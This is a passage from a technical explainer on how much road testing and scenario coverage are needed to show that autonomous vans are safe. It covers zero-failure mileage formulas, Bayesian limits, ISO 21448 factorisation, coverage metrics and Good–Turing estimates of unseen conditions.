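| 63% | 1.0 | 10 million |
| 95% | 3.0 | 30 million |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 million |

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues state that the standard's worked example uses 67% and that moving to 99% would multiply the required distance by 4.6. However, that factor fits a starting point of 63%, and from 67% it would be about 4.2.

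"95% confidence" means that if the vans' true crash rate were above the limit, they would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the distance without a crash. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the vans are safe enough, although it is easy to misread that way. Vans that meet the limit can also fail the test. Those with half the permitted crash rate would pass only 22% of the time, and even those with a tenth of it would fail about one time in four.

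The engineers can allow for crashes by choosing a longer test in advance. Allowing one crash raises the required distance to 47 million miles, and allowing two raises it to 63 million. They cannot plan a test that allows no crashes, have one at 20 million miles, and then extend the test to 47 million. With that second chance, vans with a crash rate exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

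The formula's assumption of a constant rate is also hard to meet, because it implies unchanged software. If the fleet receives an update every month, each version drives only about 830,000 miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest that a constant rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if a simple, unchanging safety system provides most of the protection.

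Successive miles are not independent when the vans keep repeating the same routes. Three million laps of a ten-mile loop add up to 30 million miles but provide much less evidence than 30 million miles of varied driving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses the case of an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. One less obvious result is that a record with some failures can let confidence in a safety limit grow towards certainty.

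### RAND's calculation for human death rates

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied nearly the same formula to US traffic deaths. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

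That is the least demanding of the three questions they asked. The others allow for failures and require far more driving:

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
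| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger because precision depends on the number of events. An estimate within 20% requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The example fleet would likewise need about 96 serious-injury crashes to measure its rate to within 20%, which would take about 96 years of driving at the target rate.

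The mileages in the third row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a 50% chance, the figure for deaths falls to 5 billion miles. If the chance stayed at 80% but the cars were 5% better than human drivers instead of 20%, the figure would rise to 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, which they acknowledge makes their results optimistic. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, which had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Many crashes also go unreported, and allowing for them would raise the human crash rate to 382 per 100 million miles, twice the official figure. The benchmark also depends on which drivers it includes. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, excluding those crashes would lower the benchmark to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and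 raise the failure-free distance to roughly 465 million miles.

They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. This is convincing for deaths but weaker for injuries and crashes, where a few million failure-free miles would be feasible. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of in 2016, but Waymo alone had 444 by January 2024. Larger fleets gather evidence sooner, but mostly while carrying passengers.

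In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND report dated because researchers have since explored many further limits of such calculations. In the same exchange, Ladkin (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025) was disappointed that the report mentions neither of its two predecessors in aerospace, one of which was Littlewood and Strigini's paper.

### What failure-free operation can show

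Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect from a program that has run for a time t without failing, if they had no opinion of it beforehand. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. The probability of running for a further time s without failure comes out as:

P(no failure in a further time s) = t / (t + s)

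When s equals t, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to expect an even chance of another billion.

The same formula works with miles. After 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the example fleet has a probability of 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%, of driving the next 10 million without one. So on this evidence alone, a fleet that has passed the 95% test still has a one-in-four chance of a serious-injury crash in the following year.

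Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers removed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each of those that remain causes failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. For a vehicle, such faults could correspond to rare road conditions that nobody has listed. Any fix may also introduce a new fault that only further operation would reveal.

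A developer's record on earlier products adds little evidence. If a method has produced a sufficiently safe system n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance.

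Strong evidence gathered before a road test can reduce the number of miles the test needs. Zhao and colleagues show this with the RAND example, supposing that the developer aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. They start from an assessor's confidence, before any driving, that the cars meet that aim, and make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the cars match the human rate, instead of RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. For the example fleet, the same method would change the requirement from 30 million miles to about 7.5 million with 90% confidence, or 52 million with 10%.

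The argument then depends on the justification for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is a sound basis for conditions the engineers considered during verification. For an unlisted condition that defeats both the driving software and the safety system, the 90% is a guess, and relying on it removes three-quarters of the miles in which the condition might have appeared.

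In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though later writers often credited it with one. They write that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and that cheaper computers now allow much longer simulated tests. But even a billion simulated hours provide little evidence if the simulator, or the program that judges the results, is wrong.

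### Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 shows how to shorten the test by counting something more frequent than harm. It splits the rate of harm into four factors:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × exposure × uncontrollability × severity

The last three are the factors of ISO 26262 turned into probabilities, with severity as the chance that the harm reaches a specified level.

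Suppose the example vans sometimes brake hard for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in one case in five, its driver fails to react in half of those, and one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a serious injury. That gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one serious-injury crash per 100 episodes. The vans can therefore brake this way once per 100,000 miles and still meet the target of one serious-injury crash per 10 million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 300,000 miles without an episode, by the zero-failure formula. The fleet covers that distance in 11 days, whereas testing the injury target directly would take three years.

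The saving in test miles depends on the one-in-100 figure, which also needs evidence. If the true proportion were one in 20, the same 300,000 miles would support only a limit of one serious-injury crash per 2 million miles. To confirm one in 100 directly, the engineers would need to observe about 300 episodes with no serious injury in any of them. At the permitted rate of one episode per 100,000 miles, that would take 30 million miles, the distance they were trying to avoid driving. The method saves driving only if the proportion comes from another source, such as crash statistics, simulation or an earlier vehicle.

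Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the equation. The first is that it uses the probability of severe harm given an uncontrollable situation, regardless of what led to it, although the same loss of control can have very different results. Suppose a rare road feature makes the vans brake once per million miles, always at a place where the collision causes a serious injury. This alone produces ten times the permitted harm. But the vans have a 74% chance of driving 300,000 miles without meeting the feature, and the average of one in 100 understates its danger.

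The second objection is that the equation covers one behaviour, but a vehicle usually has several that can cause the same harm. Ten behaviours that each occur once per 100,000 miles would each satisfy the calculation, but together they would cause ten serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles. The engineers therefore have to divide the target among the behaviours. With equal shares, each behaviour may occur only once per million miles, and a separate test of each takes 3 million miles. If all ten are equally likely to injure someone, the engineers can count them together instead, and 300,000 miles without any of the ten would be enough.

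Finally, Annex C.2 treats exposure, controllability and severity as known from field data. But all three depend on the vehicle's own choices, just as the chance of meeting an icy truck did. Each factor therefore needs either evidence from the system under test or a reason why data from other vehicles apply.

Their corrected version is the inequality used for the falling ice in the previous section, where the sum over all listed chains must not exceed the acceptance criterion. Adding a factor to each chain can separate levels of severity, so a developer can set a stricter limit for deaths than for broken bones. If two chains contribute to the same injury, the sum may count it twice, which makes the total too high and errs on the safe side.

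The inequality corrects the arithmetic, but a chain missing from the list still adds nothing to the sum. If the example fleet's listed chains add up to 0.6 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles, the vans appear to be well within their target of one. However, the unlisted causes could add more than the remaining 0.4. This is the central difficulty of any estimate made at design time, and some analysts respond by including an explicit allowance for unlisted causes.

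Moving from harm to behaviour to triggering condition reduces the miles required at each step but narrows what the test can detect. A count of serious-injury crashes includes every cause, listed or not. A count of unnecessary braking includes episodes with unlisted triggers but misses every other kind of behaviour. A count of unnecessary braking in rain misses the unlisted triggers as well. In Phoenix, a count of "fails to keep clear of the vehicle ahead" would have included the towed pickup, whether or not anyone had thought of it. Engineers should therefore count events as close to harm as their mileage allows.

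### Other ways to reduce the mileage

Betschinske and colleagues compare ten ways of reducing the distance, including the factorisation in Annex C.2 and the use of prior evidence. They worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, and took automatic emergency braking as their example. Six of the others show how varied the ideas are:

| Approach | How it saves miles | Main difficulty |
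|---|---|---|
| Count a precursor | False predictions of a collision are more frequent than false braking | The share that leads to braking can change with the software |
| Use redundancy | Engineers test each independent sensor channel against a looser target | Channels may share a weakness |
| Test sequentially | Engineers evaluate the evidence continuously and stop when it is sufficient | The error guarantee holds only with suitably strict hypotheses |
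| Choose demanding routes | Failures appear sooner, and a statistical correction removes the bias | Nobody has shown how to calculate the correction for road tests |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Close calls are more frequent than collisions | The result depends on how engineers measure closeness |
| Replay old recordings | New software runs on data from earlier drives | New sensors would have recorded something different |

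In theory, redundancy gives the largest reduction in required testing. Suppose a van's camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters, and engineers can show this by testing each sensor on about 3,000 encounters instead of testing the pair on 3 million. But if fog causes 5% of the camera's misses and makes the lidar fail at the same time, the joint rate is 50 per million. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem in software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

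Sequential testing lets engineers continue after a failure without starting again, but it isn't a practical way to shorten the test. At 99% confidence, a sequential test would be shorter than the zero-failure test only if it rejected acceptable systems more than 92% of the time.

Near misses are a more promising source of evidence. In work that Betschinske and colleagues review, researchers estimated collision rates from the most extreme near misses in ordinary driving. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a zero-failure test. The method assumes that collisions are the far end of the same distribution as near misses. This is plausible when a vehicle follows too closely, but less plausible when it never detects an object, because it may then collide without a series of near misses first.

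The researchers say that the ratings are their own judgement, and they tested none of the approaches on a vehicle. They found that every approach has substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. The industry may settle for a test distance it can afford. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggested that cars that drive themselves in limited conditions need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise at all times.

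## Measure how much of the operating conditions the tests cover

The mileage formulas give the same weight to a varied mile and a repetitive one. Coverage accounts for this difference by measuring the share of a defined set of scenarios or conditions that the tests have included. To calculate it, engineers first have to turn continuous driving into scenarios they can count.

### From recorded driving to scenarios

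A processed recording gives the position and speed of the vehicle and everything near it several times a second. Engineers cut the recording into segments, tag each segment with its features, sort them into categories and measure the values that vary within each category.

There are several ways to cut driving data into scenarios. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) started a new segment whenever the vehicle entered a new road section, so each segment held one junction or one stretch of road. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, searched for activities instead. For example, a car that changes lanes and becomes the vehicle ahead makes a "cut-in". Scenarios found this way can overlap, since another car may be overtaking at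 the same moment.

Tags come from rules with thresholds. In Schallau and colleagues' rules, a segment counts as driving through a junction if the vehicle is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. A pedestrian counts as crossing if at some moment they are in the vehicle's lane and at most 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian who leaves the lane while the vehicle is still 12 metres away gets no tag, although a van at 25 mph covers that distance in about a second.

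Finally, the engineers set a range for each parameter. For cut-ins, they might measure the gap and the speed difference in each recorded case and find gaps from 5 to 45 metres. If they base the range on the recordings alone, it excludes a 3-metre gap that no van has met, so leaving that gap untested does not lower the coverage figure.

### Three measures

*Class coverage* is the share of listed categories that the recordings contain at least once:

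class coverage = categories observed / categories listed

*Parameter coverage* is the share of the possible values within a category that the tests have reached. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, treat the ranges as the sides of a box and let each test stand for a small region around it. If w is the largest difference in a parameter that the engineers are willing to ignore, the region is 2w wide in that direction:

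tests needed = volume of the box / volume of one region

parameter coverage = volume tested / volume of the box

Suppose the example fleet's engineers test cut-ins with gaps from 5 to 45 metres and speed differences from 0 to 20 mph, by day and by night. They assume each test also covers cut-ins within 2 metres and 1 mph of it. The box has a volume of 40 × 20 × 2 = 1,600 and one region has a volume of 4 × 2 = 8, so full coverage takes 200 evenly spaced tests. If they have tested 130 of the 200 regions, parameter coverage is 65%. Halving both tolerances would raise the number of regions to 800, and the same 130 tests would then cover 16%. The engineers need to justify their tolerances, because a machine-learning model can fail in a small range of conditions between two tests that it passed.

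*Time coverage* works in the other direction, from the recordings back to the list:

time coverage = recorded time that at least one category describes / total recorded time

The table applies all three measures to 100 hours of invented driving by the example vans, with four categories that never overlap:

| Category | Scenarios found | Hours described | Regions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 2,400 | 62 | 150 of 200 |
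| Another vehicle cuts in | 180 | 1 | 130 of 200 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 480 | 4 | 70 of 200 |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | 360 | 3 | 50 of 200 |
| No category fits | – | 30 | – |
| **Coverage** | **4 of 4 classes: 100%** | **70 of 100 hours: 70%** | **400 of 800 regions: 50%** |

A developer who published only the class coverage could truthfully report 100%. The 30 undescribed hours may be mostly empty streets, but someone has to review them to find out. They might not include an encounter with a pickup being towed at an angle, because the software could classify it as "following a vehicle" and add it to a category that already looks well covered.

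### Full coverage of the list with a quarter of the driving undescribed

De Gelder and colleagues at TNO got a similar result with real traffic when they applied their measures to HighD, a public data set that researchers filmed with drones above German motorways. It covers six locations and more than 40,000 km of driving. The team treated each of 109,986 vehicles as the test vehicle and assumed that it could detect others within 100 metres. Their software found about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. The most common was following a vehicle at steady speed (102,308), and the rarest was merging between two vehicles in an occupied lane (819).

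They also defined 18 tags, such as "truck", "vehicle alongside in the left lane" and "decelerating". Their tag-based measure is stricter than class coverage, because it requires at least n scenarios for every pairing of a tag with a category:

tag coverage(n) = sum over all pairings of min(n, scenarios found) / (n × number of pairings)

The 18 tags and ten categories make 180 pairings. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, meaning every pairing appeared at least ten times. The rarest, a test vehicle changing lanes while another vehicle changed lanes to the right, appeared 12 times. For n = 100, coverage calculated from the counts is about 97%, with nearly all of the shortfall in the two rarest categories.

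Yet the ten categories described only about 75% of the recorded time. In the rest, either no other vehicle was near or none was doing anything on the list. The researchers note that adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would bring time coverage to 100%. Adding "driving on a motorway" would do the same. Time coverage is therefore easy to inflate, because an engineer would learn nothing new about those moments from either category.

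The team also used a stricter measure, checking whether each nearby vehicle ever played a main part in a scenario. Every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane did. At 15 metres some did not, because another vehicle was between them and the test vehicle. No scenario category gave a main part to a vehicle two lanes away. A moment can therefore count as described even when the description leaves out a vehicle close enough to matter.

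The researchers do not say how much coverage is enough, and they give several reasons why a high figure can mislead. False detections of cut-ins raise coverage, and missed cut-ins lower it. The recordings may also lack details that matter, which the researchers treat as a separate question of completeness. All the measures refer to the ODD, but a vehicle must also cope with conditions outside it. Ten categories on dry-looking stretches of motorway are also far fewer than a city fleet would need.

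### What finer categories do to the result

The classifier that Schallau and colleagues built shows how far the choice of categories can move the figure. It arranges features in a tree, so that "overtaking" is possible only under a road with several lanes, and each permitted combination of features is one scenario class. The team ran 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic on three maps and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle. That produced 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. They then calculated class coverage for the whole tree and for parts of it:

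| Features combined | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | Over 90% |
| Behaviour of other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Everything in the tree | 26% |

Every row describes the same driving. The coarsest list reached 100% after 12,233 segments, while 3,702 classes of the full tree never appeared. Some of those may be impossible, since the tree gives only an upper limit on how many classes can occur. If so, no amount of driving would cover 100% of the full tree.

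The segments were also spread very unevenly across the observed classes. When the team combined road layout with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of all segments. Overtaking occurred in about 50 of the segments on multi-lane roads, or 0.25%. The total of 1,104 hours overstates the variety, because it comes from little more than eight hours of simulated traffic recorded from many vehicles at once.

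A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to act on, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, including a yield sign with heavy traffic. The three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so the remedy was a different map rather than more hours on the same ones. The list of missing pairs is the method's most useful output, more useful than any of the percentages.

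With real data, finer categories also require more driving. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the car maker Audi, used a machine-learning model to sort three-second pieces of HighD into 64, 128 or 253 categories. It calculated that a data set needs 3,853 pieces for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253 to include, with 95% confidence, every category plus an extra one that occurs once in 1,000 pieces. The training data held 9,841 pieces, more than enough for 64 categories but about a third of the number needed for 128.

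The figures are approximate because the team ran 100,000 simulations, whereas their own precision formula required trillions. Still, a finer division clearly needs more data, because it creates rare categories that must each appear at least once. A coarser division needs less data but can group unlike scenarios together. The researchers found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

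Tests can also include a situation but cover it poorly. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represented traffic scenes as networks of road users and searched them for 18 hand-made patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside. They compared 17,000 scenes from six US cities with 2,050 from a simulator. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. One pattern, a vehicle leaving the lane ahead at an intersection, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. It would have been marked as covered in a yes-or-no count because it appeared in both sets. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. Even in a pattern common to both sets, the simulator had hardly any neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 metres per second (about 27 to 34 mph),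 an ordinary city speed.

### Labelling a large archive

Hand-written rules struggle to label messy real recordings, and people label them slowly. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, puts human labelling at 10 to 15 minutes per scene. The researchers had 90,000 real scenes of 5 to 15 seconds and wanted to know which of 68 types of traffic conflict each contained, such as rear-end conflicts or turns across another vehicle's path. The types come from a large US study of ordinary drivers.

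The researchers first trained a large vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on a small set of reference labels and used it to label 80,000 more scenes. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. The larger model took 69.4 seconds per scene and SCOUT took 7.3, so labeling the whole archive on one graphics processor would take about eight days with SCOUT instead of 72.

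SCOUT was slightly less accurate than the larger model. The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The larger model scored 0.84, SCOUT 0.80, and a simple statistical model using the same inputs 0.58. But a largely automated tool had produced the reference labels, which the researchers treated as human, so these scores partly measure agreement between programs.

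Wrong labels distort coverage estimates most for rare conflict types. About one in five of SCOUT's labels for turning conflicts was wrong, and it missed 28% of the real conflicts. A conflict type that never occurred could still collect a few false labels and count as observed. Having a person check the first few examples of each rare type would catch this with little effort. The archive can also miss hazards before labelling begins, because it only contains scenes flagged by sensor data, such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian and drives past without braking, the scene may never be flagged or labelled.

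### Counting outcomes as well as scenarios

A simulated test can also differ from the one the engineer requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) studies simulators that use generative AI, where a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce cars in daylight. It therefore distinguishes requested coverage, realised coverage and valid coverage, which excludes duplicates and simulator errors. In the main experiment, 304 of 360 requests (84%) produced complete evidence and the other 56 produced partial evidence. The study also records the outcome of each run and how the driving software failed.

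Outcomes matter because two scenarios with the same number of tests can carry very different risks. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path from camera images and gives a short written reason for it. The model was run on each of 1,996 real clips under eight disturbances, including fog, changed brightness and four strengths of random image noise, for a total of 15,968 tests.

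They defined the noise tolerance as the strongest noise at which the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. For all clips together it was 50. They then calculated it for each scenario, and examined how far the path shifted in the 34% of tests where the disturbance changed the model's stated reason. The last column shows how many of those shifts fell in the two most severe of six bands:

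| Scenario | Clips | Noise tolerance (70 = strongest tested) | Severe shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |

A single limit of 50 would be stricter than necessary for passing and possibly too loose for edging around a parked vehicle, where the tolerance was 30, a figure based on only seven clips. More importantly, tolerance was a poor guide to severity. Stop signals tolerated the strongest noise, but their share of severe shifts was four times that of lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights stay visible through heavy noise, but that misreading one turns "stop" into "go".

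Across the full set of disturbances, their counts do not support their description of such failures as rare. The stated reason changed in 25% of the stop-signal tests and 26% of the lane-keeping tests. Severe shifts therefore made up about 2.9% of all stop-signal tests and 0.8% of all lane-keeping tests, so the difference between the two kinds of test remains.

The severity result is better supported than the tolerances, because stop signals kept the higher tolerance in only 56% of the researchers' repeated resamples of their clips. The study also covers only one model, and a large shift in a planned path does not necessarily lead to a collision. Even so, a coverage table that marked both scenarios "tested under noise" would give an engineer no reason to spend the next thousand tests on stop signals. The table also needs a failure rate and a measure of severity beside the number of tests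 for each scenario.

### What full coverage leaves out, and how to check a claim

All of these figures depend on which conditions are listed. If the list for the car in Tempe had included pedestrians at crosswalks but not elsewhere, tests could have reached 100% coverage without anyone crossing mid-block. Tests can cover the whole list while any number of hazards are missing from it. Estimating the probability of encountering an unlisted hazard requires a different calculation, based on how often rare categories occur.

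An assessor should therefore first ask who wrote the categories and when. If the engineers who designed the vans also wrote the list, the same oversight can affect both. If software derived the categories from the recordings, as in the study with Audi, class coverage on those recordings is close to 100% by construction and is no evidence of good testing. A high figure is much more meaningful if someone outside the company fixed the list before the driving began.

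A reviewer should next ask for the share of driving that fitted no category and a random sample of it. If 1% of the uncategorized segments contain something new, a reviewer who watches 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. Sampling the largest categories also helps, because a broad category such as "following a vehicle" can include odd cases that nobody has noticed.

For rare combinations, the assessor needs the actual counts, because a percentage can conceal that a combination never appeared in the tests. Each combination with a count of zero should have a stated reason: it cannot occur, the test area does not contain it, or nobody has tested it yet. The van team can find a yield sign on a busy road by changing the route or the map, but it can dismiss a combination as impossible only if someone has checked that claim against real traffic. The assessor should also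 ask how many separate drives produced each count, because 50 views of one overtaking car are one event.

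## Estimate the conditions that have not been seen

Engineers can also use the counts that an assessor asks for to estimate how often a vehicle will meet categories that its records do not contain. The total probability of those categories is the *missing mass*. It applies to future driving, unlike coverage metrics, which compare past driving with a list.

The missing mass can include conditions the designers anticipated. If they listed funeral processions but the vans have never met one, funeral processions belong to it. A condition they did not list leaves the missing mass as soon as a reviewer finds it in a recording and names it, even if the vans handle it badly.

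### Categories seen exactly once

The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass while working to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate needs only two numbers:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once, called "singles" below.

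Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the idea as leaving out one observation at a time. The omitted observation counts as new if its category appears nowhere in the remaining records. This happens for exactly f₁ of the n observations, the ones whose category was recorded only once. Each omitted observation stands in for the next one the vehicle will make, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next one is new.

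The derivation takes two lines. A category with probability p is absent from n observations with probability (1 − p)^n, so the average missing mass is:

average missing mass after n observations = sum over all categories of p × (1 − p)^n

A category appears exactly once in n + 1 observations if it turns up in one of the n + 1 positions and in none of the others:

average number of singles in n + 1 observations = sum over all categories of (n + 1) × p × (1 − p)^n

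Dividing the second line by n + 1 gives the first. This result is exact for any number of categories. The estimate is approximate because it uses n observations instead of n + 1, and one actual count instead of an average. The missing observation makes the estimate slightly too high, by at most 2/(n + 1) on average (Lee and Böhme, 2024, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*).

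Suppose the example fleet's engineers cut 300,000 miles of recordings into one-mile segments and find 60 categories that each appear in only one segment. One segment can contain several categories, which the original method did not allow. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, show that the same formula then gives the expected number of unseen categories per segment. For the vans, the results are:

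- missing mass: 60 / 300,000 = 0.0002 per mile
- encounters with unseen categories: 0.0002 × 10 million miles = 2,000 a year
- serious-injury crashes, if one encounter in 1,000 causes one: 2 a year

The target is one such crash a year from all causes, but the unseen categories alone would produce two. In an earlier example, the listed hazards added up to 0.6 crashes a year, which left 0.4 for everything else. The unseen categories would produce five times that amount.

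The 2,000 encounters could involve 2,000 different oddities that each occur once a year, or 20 that each occur a hundred times a year. The engineers would respond very differently to the two cases.

### How far to trust the number

If the singles turn up independently, a count of 60 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 77 for the average count, which corresponds to roughly 1,500 to 2,600 encounters a year. The true range is somewhat wider because the missing mass also depends on which categories the vans happened to meet.

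Guarantees that hold for every possible set of probabilities are much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses one such bound: the probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With n = 300,000 segments and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0032, or 16 times the estimate itself, which would allow another 32,000 encounters a year. Better mathematics cannot close this gap entirely. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small percentage error for all distributions. An error of 0.001 is small relative to a missing mass of 0.3, but it is five times the fleet's estimate of 0.0002. The engineers therefore need to assume something about how the rare categories are distributed.

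A test on real text suggests that the estimate can work reasonably well in practice. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, compared it with how often phrases in a held-back text had continuations that were not in the earlier text. For phrases seen between one and 1,000 times, the estimate followed the measured rate closely but was about 6% to 14% too low. An error of that size would hardly matter for the vans. A better formula would not help much either. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

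For a single named category that has never appeared, the engineers can use the zero-failure formula instead. At 95% confidence, the category's frequency is at most about 3/n, or one in 100,000 segments, which still allows 100 encounters a year. A thousand unseen categories, each with that upper bound, could add up to one encounter every 100 miles, so this method is a poor way to bound their total frequency.

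Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species, so a test that triggers unfamiliar behaviour discovers a new one. If no test has exposed an error so far, the first error will be a new species, so the chance of an error on the next test is at most the chance of discovering a new species. The same argument is valid for the vans, but it only limits serious-injury crashes to 2,000 a year, which is too weak to be useful. To reduce that limit to two, the engineers have to assume that one encounter in 1,000 causes serious injury.

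### Collecting every category

A different approach sets the number of observations needed to see everything at least once. Statisticians call this the coupon collector's problem, after collectors who buy picture cards at random until they have the full set. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned it into a rule for ending data collection:

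1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate the frequency of each.
2. Add one imaginary type with a chosen frequency, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that completed the set in, say, 99% of the simulations.
5. Stop collecting if the real data set is larger than that number and no new type has turned up.

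The worked example has 45 invented motorway types and 50,000 samples. If the engineers add an imaginary type with a frequency of one in 10,000, they need 46,561 samples to see every type with 99% confidence. They have more than that, so they can claim with 99% confidence that no type that common is missing. For a frequency of one in 100,000, they would need 512,982 samples and would have to keep driving to collect them.

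The simulation adds little when the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others. For the first case, the zero-failure formula gives almost the same answer, 4.6 × 10,000 = 46,000 draws. The known types affect the number of draws needed when some of them are also rare. An invented city data set had fifteen types with frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in 2,000. Even an imaginary type as common as one in 1,000 required 46,007 draws there at 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 for the motorway.

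Roßberg and colleagues used this rule to calculate how much data their motorway categories required. At 95% confidence, they can claim to have captured only categories that occur at least once in 1,000 three-second pieces, and this holds only for their list of 64 categories. Capturing a category ten times rarer would require 29,544 pieces, three times as many as they had.

A category that appears in one of every 1,000 three-second pieces would occur on average once every 50 minutes of driving. The example vans drive 400,000 hours a year, so they would meet it 480,000 times. This estimate assumes that the pieces represent ordinary driving, but Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane each made up about a third. The frequencies in their data therefore differ from those on the road.

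The rule also never allows data collection to stop while the records contain a single, meaning a category seen only once. After n observations, a single has an estimated frequency of 1/n, and seeing it with 95% confidence takes about 3n observations. The motorway list with 128 categories needed about three times the data available, which is the result one single would produce. With 60 singles, the example fleet would need about 2.1 million segments instead of 300,000. New singles would probably appear during that driving and raise the requirement again.

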